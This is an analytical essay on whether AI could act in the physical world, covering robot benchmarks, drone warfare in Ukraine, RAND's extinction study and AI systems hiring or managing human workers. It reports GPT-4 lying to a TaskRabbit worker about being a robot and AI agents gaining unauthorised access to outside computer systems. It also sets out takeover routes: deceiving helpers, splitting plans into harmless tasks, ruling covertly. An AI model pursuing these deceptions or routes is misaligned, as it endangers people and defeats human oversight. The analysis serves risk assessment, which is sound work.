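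The paradox still held in 2026 for language models working without specialised help. According to Anthropic, its Claude models found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Yet when Berman and colleagues had several language models steer a real robot dog once around an office hallway, all of them failed. Some could not tell when they had reached a turning, and others overshot it and went back the way they had come. In another test, one model mistook a reflection in a glass door for its target and headed for the door.

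The paradox is a tendency with many exceptions. Humanoid robots can now outsprint people, and some of the hardest problems for people, such as predicting the weather a month ahead, are also hard for computers. Moravec's explanation also looks incomplete now that cheap hardware has passed his estimate of the human brain's computing power. A shortage of computing power probably held robots back in 1980, but a shortage of robot data seems at least as important today, since mathematics and programming have no such shortage.

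### Tests borrowed from animal research

Psychologists test animals' cognition by hiding food behind a screen or in a tube and watching what the animal does. The Animal-AI environment recreates such experiments in a simulated arena, where a program moves a ball-shaped body to collect green and yellow spheres. Its test set has 900 tasks on ten levels. The early levels require little more than going to a visible reward. Level 8 tests object permanence, the understanding that things out of sight still exist, and level 10 requires using tools.

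More than 60 entrants competed in the first contest, in 2019. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) later gave 40 of the contest's tasks to three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received an image of the arena and replied with commands to turn a given number of degrees or go forward a given number of steps. Each model attempted every task three times. They completed some tasks on the first two levels and almost none on the harder ones. Fifty-nine children aged six to ten, who had played the same 40 tasks for an earlier study, did clearly better overall. The models also never beat the ten best programs from the contest, though those programs had trained in the environment.

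The children had some advantages over the models. They could correct their movements continuously, while a model got no visual feedback until its whole command had finished, so a model that turned fully around could miss a reward at its side. The models had at most 30 turns per task and kept no memory from one task to the next. Some of their failures may therefore reflect clumsy controls rather than a lack of common sense. The experiments come from animal research, but the study tested no animals, so it does not show whether the models would have done better than a cat. All three models are more than two years old.

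### Passing the butter

For Butter-Bench, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on practical work, had language models direct a real robot. The robot was a small wheeled machine, similar to a robot vacuum cleaner, with a camera and a map of the building. It had no arms, and its own software handled the driving, so the test measured only the models' planning. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people who did not know the building or the tasks did the same tasks by remote control.

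| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the parcels near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which parcel contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in steps of up to 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 100% |

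The best model varied from task to task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 40 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for people. Sharrock and colleagues attributed the 60 per cent score for route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and repeated failed attempts sometimes let the robot drift round the corner. In separate trials, a robot went to photograph some stairs so that it could warn people about them, and drove off the edge. The scores are rough because there were only five attempts per task. Two successes in five are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent.

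Newer models have done better in later tests with other robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of staff with no robotics expertise programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and the team with Claude worked about twice as fast as the team without it. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found that Claude could do most of the work by itself, though it still struggled to move the ball precisely.

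Andon Labs' next test, described in Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, requires a model to write software that makes a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. The test has five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. The target for each part is the score achieved by software that Andon's staff wrote with the help of coding agents. Andon tested fifteen models, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best, Fable 5, reached the target on four parts in its best runs, and on three when Andon averaged its runs. On mapping, it got only about halfway to the target. When it flew the real drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway and crashed the drone into the wall.

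The drone flew slowly in one office with few people, so the test is weak evidence of how such software would work in a crowd. But finding and following one person is a level 1 ability, and an attacker could provide the missing map.

Berman and colleagues also gave language models eleven navigation tasks with a simulated robot dog that already knew how to walk. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. Telling a model which way the robot was facing, in degrees, improved performance in every set-up they tried, whereas colouring the image to show distance did little or nothing. A mobile robot could carry a compass, so part of this weakness is easy to fix. Problems with remembering a layout and planning a long route look harder to fix. When two models had to plan a route through a difficult course in advance from a map, neither completed a single run, even after twenty practice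 attempts.

Moravec found that factory customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. They accepted robots that went six months without a mistake.

### Is AI dumber than a cat?

Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research for 12 years, has long compared language models unfavourably with pets. In a February 2023 post reproduced in *LLM vs. a cat?*, he wrote that a house cat has "way more common sense and understanding of the world" than any language model. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he argued that language models fool people into thinking the models are smart because they handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Later that year, in Paris, he pointed out that there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere.

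LeCun's explanation, as reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, is that text leaves out most of what matters in the physical world. All the text on the internet is about 10¹⁴ bytes, and a four-year-old has taken in as much through sight alone. If the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, that is about 1.7 megabytes a second. LeCun also thinks that predicting video pixel by pixel cannot work, because nobody can predict every droplet of a splash. His company, AMI, instead trains networks to predict a simplified description of a scene. He has a large stake in being right, since AMI has reportedly raised $1 billion.

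Counting bytes is a poor way to measure learning. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn that dropped things fall and that objects are solid. AI developers can also train on video, and LeCun's company does. If his argument is correct, it shows that text is the wrong training material, but it gives little indication of how long machines will remain behind cats. Other researchers are working on the same gap. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes tests of whether a video model can keep track of an object inside a moving container and predict that a large object won't fit through a small hole.

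The comparison also depends on which abilities count. *LLM vs. a cat?* cautions that "smart" covers many different abilities. A cat judges distances and remembers where it has been, which language models do badly, but it cannot read a wiring diagram. Engineers can build a useful robot without reproducing everything a cat can do. They can give a language model a separate program for walking, a compass and a map, and leave the planning to the model.

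Some 2026 evidence does support LeCun. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of a model's record of what it had done and seen during a task with a robot arm, performance usually changed little and sometimes improved. The models were evidently relying on the last few steps rather than building up an understanding of the scene. A robot that has to trace a fault through a power station would need to use more than the last few steps.

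According to Mind Matters, LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI soon becoming powerful enough to endanger people was "complete B.S." A lack of physical common sense would be a serious obstacle at level 4 but would matter much less at level 3, because the people doing the physical work would supply that common sense too.

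## Causing harm through existing weapons and infrastructure

Killing and destroying require much less dexterity than maintenance does. An explosive drone only has to reach its target once, without gripping, turning or sorting anything, and the explosive supplies the force. If it destroys a large electrical transformer, replacing it requires cranes, skilled electricians and a new transformer, which can take more than a year to arrive. The war in Ukraine shows how much killing existing machines can do. Both armies are critically short of soldiers (The Week, *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield*, 2026), which gives them a strong reason to automate whatever they can.

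### Drones in Ukraine

In January 2026 Latvia's intelligence service, the SAB, estimated that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Ukraine's General Staff reported a similar share for September, when it counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded, 32,739 of them (71 per cent) by drones. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones from January to late October, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

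These are one side's claims about its enemy's losses. Ukrainian units film each hit and earn points that they can exchange for equipment. This gives them a reason to claim doubtful hits, although officials check the videos. Latvia supports Ukraine and may rely partly on the same data.

Russia and Ukraine each planned to make more than 7 million drones in 2026, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026), though the Russian figure comes from Ukraine's defence ministry. That is about 19,000 a day for each country. In October the ministry said that drone deliveries to Ukrainian forces were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports this as a production figure. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January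 and October, or about 190 a day, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026).

The number of hits has grown too. President Zelenskyy said that drones hit 819,737 Russian targets in 2025, as hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026) reports. According to Hodunova's *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026), drones hit more than a million targets in the first six and a half months of 2026, and the monthly count rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June.

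If Ukraine kept to its plan, it made about 5.8 million drones in the ten months in which drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers:

5.8 million ÷ 302,000 ≈ 19 drones per casualty

This is not a success rate, because many of the drones scouted, carried supplies or hit vehicles. But an army can accept many failures from a cheap weapon, while no power company could use a repair robot that worked one time in 19.

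All this killing has not given either army control of the other's country. The SAB thinks drones make local fighting more dynamic but make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side.

### How much of the steering is automatic

Most small attack drones are first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by watching live video from the drone's camera. Some carry software that keeps following a target once the pilot has picked it, which helps if jamming cuts the radio link near the end of the flight. Pilots control others throughout the flight over a long trailing optical fibre, which jamming can't affect. Long-range drones usually fly by autopilot to a location chosen before launch, so they need no pilot, but most don't recognise anything on the way.

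*Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes the systems in Ukraine as a mix of autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled. Official tallies of hits and missions don't show how many were guided by software. A ground-robot commander quoted in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) says humans still provide "judgment, control, and responsibility". Britain and Ukraine have agreed to share battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

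The casualty figures are therefore mostly evidence about drone hardware, and cheap drones have been physically capable of killing people for years. AI controllers are catching up, as Andon Labs' drone test suggests, although jamming and camouflage make a battlefield much harder to fly in than an office.

### Robots on the ground

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) describes a brigade in which about 95 per cent of the robots' tasks are deliveries or evacuations and only 2 per cent are combat. A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms over ground where a drone would soon spot a truck, and people load and unload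 it.

Some ground robots are used in combat. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried one to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot drove ashore and fired a machine gun with AI-assisted targeting. Zelenskyy said in April that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that the soldiers in it had surrendered. More often, ground robots prepare the way for soldiers. *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, in which they broke through enemy lines and disrupted the defences ahead of the infantry.

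Ground robots suffer heavy losses. Ukrainian drones hit more than 3,000 Russian ground robots between January and mid-September, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). One Ukrainian battalion's robots failed to reach wounded soldiers in four out of five attempts. In another case, a soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days, and Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him back. Bidochko argues that losing the robots was worthwhile because the alternative was to risk a rescue team each time. An AI with machines to spare could also decide that such losses were acceptable.

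### The people behind each machine

In the best-known example of a robot holding ground by itself, a remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers beside it. It still relied on people, who must have serviced it about 22 times, since *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that it underwent maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

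| System | Who builds it | Who loads and launches it | Who steers it | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | Workers in factories and workshops | Usually a crew of two to four, including the pilot | One pilot, sometimes with software for the last stretch | Nobody after a hit, since it explodes |
| Long-range attack drone | Factory workers | A launch crew | Usually nobody during the flight | Nobody after launch |
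| Armed ground robot | Factory workers | Soldiers, who fit the ammunition and batteries | At least one remote operator | Soldiers or technicians, every two days in the 45-day mission |

Russia's drone branch gives a rough idea of how many people are needed. It had 101,000 people in 2026 and planned to reach 165,500 by the end of the year. If they used all 7 million planned drones, that would be 42 to 69 drones per person a year. The real figure is lower because this leaves out factory workers and drone crews in other branches. The work does not take long to learn, since Russia has cut its training for drone operators from three months to two. Ukraine also still needs trained ground-robot operators, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

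Better software could replace many of the pilots, but armies would still need people to fit explosives, change batteries and free jammed tracks, because these jobs require hands. An AI would have to hire or deceive people to do them, or wait for better robots. After more than four years of war, flying and driving are much closer to full automation than loading and repairs. This suggests that the manual work is harder to automate, but it doesn't prove that machines couldn't do it, because armies already have soldiers available and robot hands are expensive.

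### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Killing every human is a far larger task than killing soldiers at a front. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would refute it. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They did not count the collapse of society as success if anybody survived to rebuild the species.

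They examined nuclear war, pathogens and greenhouse gases. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war, even if it could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

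The study found pathogens harder to dismiss, and could neither rule out extinction by pandemic nor determine whether it was a likely risk. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, it would have to kill about 99.99995 per cent. But even if 800,000 people survived, they would be scattered, about 100 in a former city of a million, and would have lost the society that fed them. RAND warns that such a population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find another way to reach them.

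Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and several hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would help cause it. Someone would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale without the rest of the world noticing what they were for.

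The study concludes that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems behind the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer says that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The last one matters because somebody would have to go after the survivors once society had collapsed. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, describes a similar argument from one sceptic, who expects powerful AI to arrive before AI that can sustain itself. The sceptic argues that if civilisation collapsed before AI could sustain itself, the AI would stop running and some people would survive.

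This argument works well for a pandemic but less well for greenhouse gases. The gases that worried RAND stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the warming would continue after the machines had stopped. According to The Sociable, RAND gave three minimum capabilities for that scenario, and survival without maintainers is not among them. An AI that did not care about its own survival might therefore need only three of the four, if it could finish producing the gases before anyone stopped it.

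### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that works to raise awareness of such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND's study gives no reason why a system much cleverer than its authors would confine itself to three methods. A reader replied that the Observatory should name another. Three cases can't prove that there is no fourth, but nobody can estimate how difficult a method would be until someone describes it.

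The Observatory's more important objection is that an attacker can take power without killing most of the population. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan.

The Rotterdam figure leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting, but including them hardly changes the argument. A larger problem for the argument is that the bombers had an army behind them. German soldiers occupied the country for five years and relied on Dutch officials and workers to keep it running. An AI that frightened a government into surrendering would also need people or machines to enforce its orders.

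RAND's fourth requirement is weaker if the AI has no deadline. In RAND's pandemic scenario, society collapses while the AI still depends on it. An AI that already ruled could keep its human maintainers at work until it had built machines to replace them, and only then decide whether to keep the people. However, it would have to prevent revolt and sabotage until the machines were ready.

### What network access adds

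An AI with network access can use existing machines in many places at once, without building or moving anything. Valves, circuit breakers, vehicles and robots increasingly take commands from computers. RAND has warned in a separate paper that millions of robots might be only "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", but adds that manufacturers could reduce the danger by properly applying existing good practice for such systems.

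OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents gained unauthorised access to real outside computer systems in 2026. Access to a computer does not necessarily give control of a physical process. At a waterworks, for example, the office computers hold emails and bills, while separate computers run the pumps, and a well-designed plant allows very little traffic between the two. An intruder who reached the pump controls would still have to understand how that particular plant works. Even then, a mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of the computer's commands, and staff can often disconnect the computer and operate the equipment by hand.

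These barriers sometimes fail. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Utility staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attack showed that a purely digital intrusion can have physical effects and that people on site can reverse some of them quickly. The staff could not have restored power so quickly if the attack had destroyed the transformers or if nobody had known how to run the substations manually.

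Cutting off a service is much easier than providing it. A grid operator has to match supply to demand from second to second and repair whatever breaks, but an intruder can cause a blackout without being able to do either. An AI's success at sabotaging infrastructure would therefore be poor evidence that it could run that infrastructure.

RAND has run exercises about a more extreme case, in which an AI controls robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. The scenario assumes this control, so the exercises can't be used to estimate how likely an AI is to gain it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber attacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis.

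### Which level each route reaches

| Route | Level it could reach | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|
| A few armed drones or ground robots | 1 | People have to load and repair them |
| Drones by the million | 1, or 2 if used against civilians on a huge scale | Large factories and tens of thousands of crew members |
| Disrupting power or water | 1, or 2 if the failure were widespread and lasted for months | Staff can repair equipment and run some of it by hand |
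| Nuclear war | 2 | Some people would survive |
| A pandemic | 2, possibly including extinction | Isolated communities |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | 2, including extinction | Vast chemical production that nobody stops |
| Threats backed by any of these | 3 | People have to keep obeying and working |

The war in Ukraine belongs at level 1 despite its terrible casualties, because neither society has collapsed. No route in the table leads to level 4, because weapons can kill the people an AI depends on but can't do their jobs.

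Automated weapons could make the biggest difference at level 3. Dictators have sometimes fallen because their soldiers refused to shoot. An AI with drones that choose their own targets would need fewer people willing to enforce its orders, but the people who charged and armed the drones could still go on strike.

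## Using people in place of robots

The people who load and repair drones don't need to know who planned the mission. An AI that could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten such people could get physical work done without building a robot. It could also run an organisation whose staff follow its instructions because that is their job.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can act beyond its owner's servers as long as it can talk to users or reach the internet, and that sometimes it may only have to ask for help. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had done nothing to win them over beyond flattering them. Text written by a language model once led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable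 than any person, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

The first two examples are not strong enough evidence for the third claim. GPT-4o's admirers only had to complain, whereas a helper in an AI takeover would have to keep working, perhaps for years, and might go to prison. The parade listing reached the public through a website run by people. Two laboratory assistants could do enormous harm only if the AI already knew exactly what to make and could talk them through work that normally takes months of practice.

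### Paying strangers

The most famous case of an AI hiring a person is from 2023, and it is weak evidence that AI could use people in place of robots. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the evaluation team that later became METR tested whether the model could get help from people. GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for it, and the job involved no physical work.

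Services built to let AI hire people appeared in early 2026. RentAHuman, the best known, lets AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software) search for workers, post paid tasks and release payment after receiving proof of the work. In December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles on its website but gave no count of completed tasks.

The public data suggest that few of the early tasks led to any work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. The site marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. The tasks offered 12,049 places in total, and workers had filled about 295 of them, or 2.4 per cent. (The paper once gives 295 as a number of tasks, but its breakdown makes sense only if it means places.) Workers had sent in 50,953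 applications, so the low share was not due to a lack of willing workers.

It is also hard to tell how many of the employers were AI systems. About a third of the February tasks came through channels meant for software, though people can use those too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 531 had already been marked as cancelled. Removing advertisements and the like left 779 real tasks. The site labelled the requester as an agent or bot for 72 of them, and these requesters used only 20 names between them. Three-quarters of the 72 tasks required some action in the physical world, compared with 45 per cent of those from requesters labelled human. The labels are unreliable, and the study did not follow any task to its end.

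In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile on its investor's website, the company says successful uses include picking up supplies, photographing shops and recording household chores to train robots. Its rivals have done little business. One, RentHuman.com, had earned $92 in total by late November, according to TrustMRR's *RentHuman.com*.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his labour on RentAHuman for two days and earned nothing. According to Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, he cut his rate from $20 an hour to $5 without receiving an offer, then applied for tasks himself. One agent accepted him almost at once to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110. When he realised the job was a publicity stunt for a start-up, he stopped answering, and the agent could do no more than send him ten messages within a day and then write to his work email.

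Andon Labs had more success when an AI agent in its office hired a man to assemble a gym. The company reports in *Towards a happy future with AI employers* that the agent paid him ten times the minimum wage. He had guessed from its voice on the phone that it was a bot, and he didn't mind. An AI that offers good pay for ordinary work may not need to deceive anybody.

Mehta and Deshkumar also found more suspicious offers among the February tasks. These offered to pay for fake accounts, the use of someone's identity and scouting places, with scouting typically paying $10 per worker. They had direct evidence that people were behind some of these offers, but none that an AI had pursued a harmful plan of its own. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with one false alarm. Such rules could still miss a plan split into harmless-looking tasks, a problem that *From Language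 Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) raises. For example, if one worker photographs a gate and another collects a parcel, neither sees anything suspicious to report.

### Running a shop or a laboratory

An AI gets steadier help from an organisation than from a series of strangers. In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock and advertised for staff. It held about 20 interviews by video call, with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It then hired two full-time workers, who are legally employed by Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026).

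Luna has been a poor manager. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and for months did nothing about a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon's staff told it to look for the policy, and people at the company carried out the dismissal. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. An AI that pays its helpers has to earn or steal the money, and at that rate Luna would spend the rest in under a year.

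These are faults of memory and judgement, which better software could fix. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether workers would obey an AI against their employer's wishes, because Luna's authority comes from Andon Labs. If the company told the staff to ignore Luna, they presumably would.

Laboratories are more automated than shops, and some already let customers order experiments over the internet. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned well-known chemical reactions and ran them on a machine that measures and mixes liquids. Coscientist made the decisions itself, but people carried the plates of samples between machines. A remote laboratory also needs staff to restock chemicals and clear blockages. The staff may not know what an experiment is for, so checking orders before they run is a better safeguard than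 relying on staff to notice a dangerous one.

### Ten times as much output from human workers

AI direction of human workers could matter far beyond shops and laboratories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, describes it as the first stage of much faster growth in physical production, before robots take over the work. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and an AI would watch what they did and advise each of them in real time. It would also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories, and track everyone on a large project so that it could change the plan as work went on. This wouldn't require better robots, so it could begin as soon as the software was good enough.

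Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold. The last column shows what happens if each gain is only half as large.

| Factor | Their estimate | Half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| All three multiplied | 12, given as about 10 | 4.5 |

The estimated doubling of each worker's productivity is based partly on studies that found the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. An AI could pass on what those workers know, such as which fault to look for first, but not their strength or manual skill. On a production line where the machines set the pace, a faster worker produces no more. Davidson and Hadshar also cite the range of American labourers' wages, $13 to $26 an hour, but wages vary with the cost of living and bargaining power as well as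 with output.

The factor of three for organisations is the largest and probably the least reliable. It assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the top firms. Some top firms owe their lead to newer machines or a better location, which advice can't supply, and some charge higher prices, which raises the value of their output but not its quantity. Good firms also tend to attract good workers, so multiplying the first two factors partly counts the same advantage twice.

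The third factor requires doubling the number of manual workers by moving people out of desk jobs. That is just about imaginable in a rich country, but worldwide most workers already do manual jobs. If 60 of every 100 workers did manual jobs, moving the other 40 into them would multiply the number of manual workers by only 1.67. The new workers would also need equipment. A second shift can drive the same lorries at night, but an aluminium smelter already runs around the clock, so extra staff would produce hardly any more metal.

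A tenfold increase therefore looks closer to an upper limit than a central estimate, at least until the extra workers have built more factories and machinery. Even a 4.5-fold increase would be extraordinary, and an AI that ruled through willing workers could use it to build robots to replace them.

### Cameras and earpieces

Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version of AI-directed labour, in which an AI supplies all the knowledge and unskilled people wear head cameras and follow its instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

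Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would be needed to do the work that robots can't. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with people filling the gaps, as they do in almost fully automated factories today. She thinks thousands of people might be enough. Lee first says tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether the number is in the millions, the tens of millions or the hundreds of millions. He expects the number to be larger because the work is spread across many places. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential and its robots can do 99 per cent of the work, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1 per cent. The same goes for logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables.

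Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four people working 40 hours each. At that rate, five thousand people could staff around 1,200 posts, which is very few for a whole industrial economy. Travelling crews could look after many more sites if faults could wait until they arrived. Cotra's number is therefore plausible only if robots handle nearly all urgent problems, or if the AI needs far fewer sites than the present economy has.

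Neither of them gives a detailed count, and Cotra says she would like somebody to make one. An AI can use an earpiece to talk a person through replacing a fuse, but a beginner will weld a cracked pipe badly however good the instructions are. So an AI might need skilled people for years after it had learned everything they could put into words.

### Refusal, mistakes and secrecy

People can refuse, as Rogers did, or go to the police, so a plan is harder to keep secret when it needs more helpers. If each helper has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody does is about 90 per cent for ten helpers, 37 per cent for a hundred and less than one in 20,000 for a thousand. An AI might keep a small attack at level 1 secret, or even the preparation of a pathogen at level 2, particularly if its helpers didn't understand what they were doing, but it could not hide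 a plan that thousands of helpers understood.

Control at level 3 doesn't have to be secret. Most people do what their employer asks if the work seems lawful and they are paid, and that may not change when the boss is an AI. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* that people managed by AI accept lower pay without losing motivation. However, workers who tolerate low pay might still strike over the loss of political freedom, which is a much greater grievance.

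Workers' mistakes could hurt an AI even if every worker were loyal. The AI can learn about the physical work only through cameras, instruments and people's reports. More than a third of the real tasks in YeckehZaare's sample called for a photograph as proof, but a photograph of a closed panel does not show whether the worker tightened the connections behind it. A worker who wanted to resist quietly could do the job badly and still send the photograph.

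As robots improved, an AI would need fewer people. Cotra argues that this changes the danger, because once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have to govern something like a country, but it could house, pay and watch a few hundred. Each of those few hundred would have more power because they would be harder to replace, but the group would be much easier to guard.

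## The industry that keeps AI running

The industry that supplies an AI's chips and electricity determines how many people the AI would have to hire, coerce or replace. In January 2026 Cotra introduced the term "self-sufficient AI" for a set of AI systems and supporting chips, power stations, factories and robots that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term vague enough that some people already apply it to current models.

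To meet the definition, AI systems have to maintain what they run on and also grow. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares this maintenance to a body's constant battle against entropy. The systems could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit onto the same chips, but once those gains ran out they would need more mines, factories and power stations. AI systems that ran on leftover machines for 50 years and then stopped working would not qualify.

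Cotra ties the milestone to extinction because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would cause its own shutdown too. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, had already made this point in a blog post about AI systems with long-term goals. The AI might hope to learn the necessary work afterwards, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could practise first, but people would notice it making its own chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. A reader objected that the post overlooks obvious ways round these obstacles because its author had not tried to plan from the AI's point of view. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes one such way, in which an AI secretly rules one country through people it controls and builds its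 robots underground.

An AI able to run a power station through robots might still not be self-sufficient. If everyone died while people were still doing that job, the AI could have too few robots to take over. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between ability and deployment to last long, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate any work that machines could do more cheaply.

### From the data centre to the mine

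The table traces the supply chain back from a running model. The last column gives rough estimates of what would happen if only one link stopped.

| Link | What people do by hand | What machines and software already do | When running models would be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Reseat and swap parts, connect cables | Detect faults, diagnose most of them, move work to spare machines | Minutes for one job, months for total capacity |
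| Cooling | Mend pumps and leaks, change filters | Control temperature and flow | Minutes if the pumps stop, weeks or months if only the upkeep does |
| Electricity | Repair lines and turbines, help restart a failed grid | Match supply to demand, disconnect faulty equipment | Seconds, or a few days with backup generators |
| Fuel | Drill, dig, deliver, maintain pipelines | Pump gas and oil | Days for gas, weeks or months for coal, a year or more for uranium |
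| Chips | Maintain and adjust production machines | Carry silicon wafers between machines and process them | Years, since existing chips keep working |
| Lithography machines | Assemble, install and service them | Print circuit patterns on wafers | Years, though chip output would fall within months |
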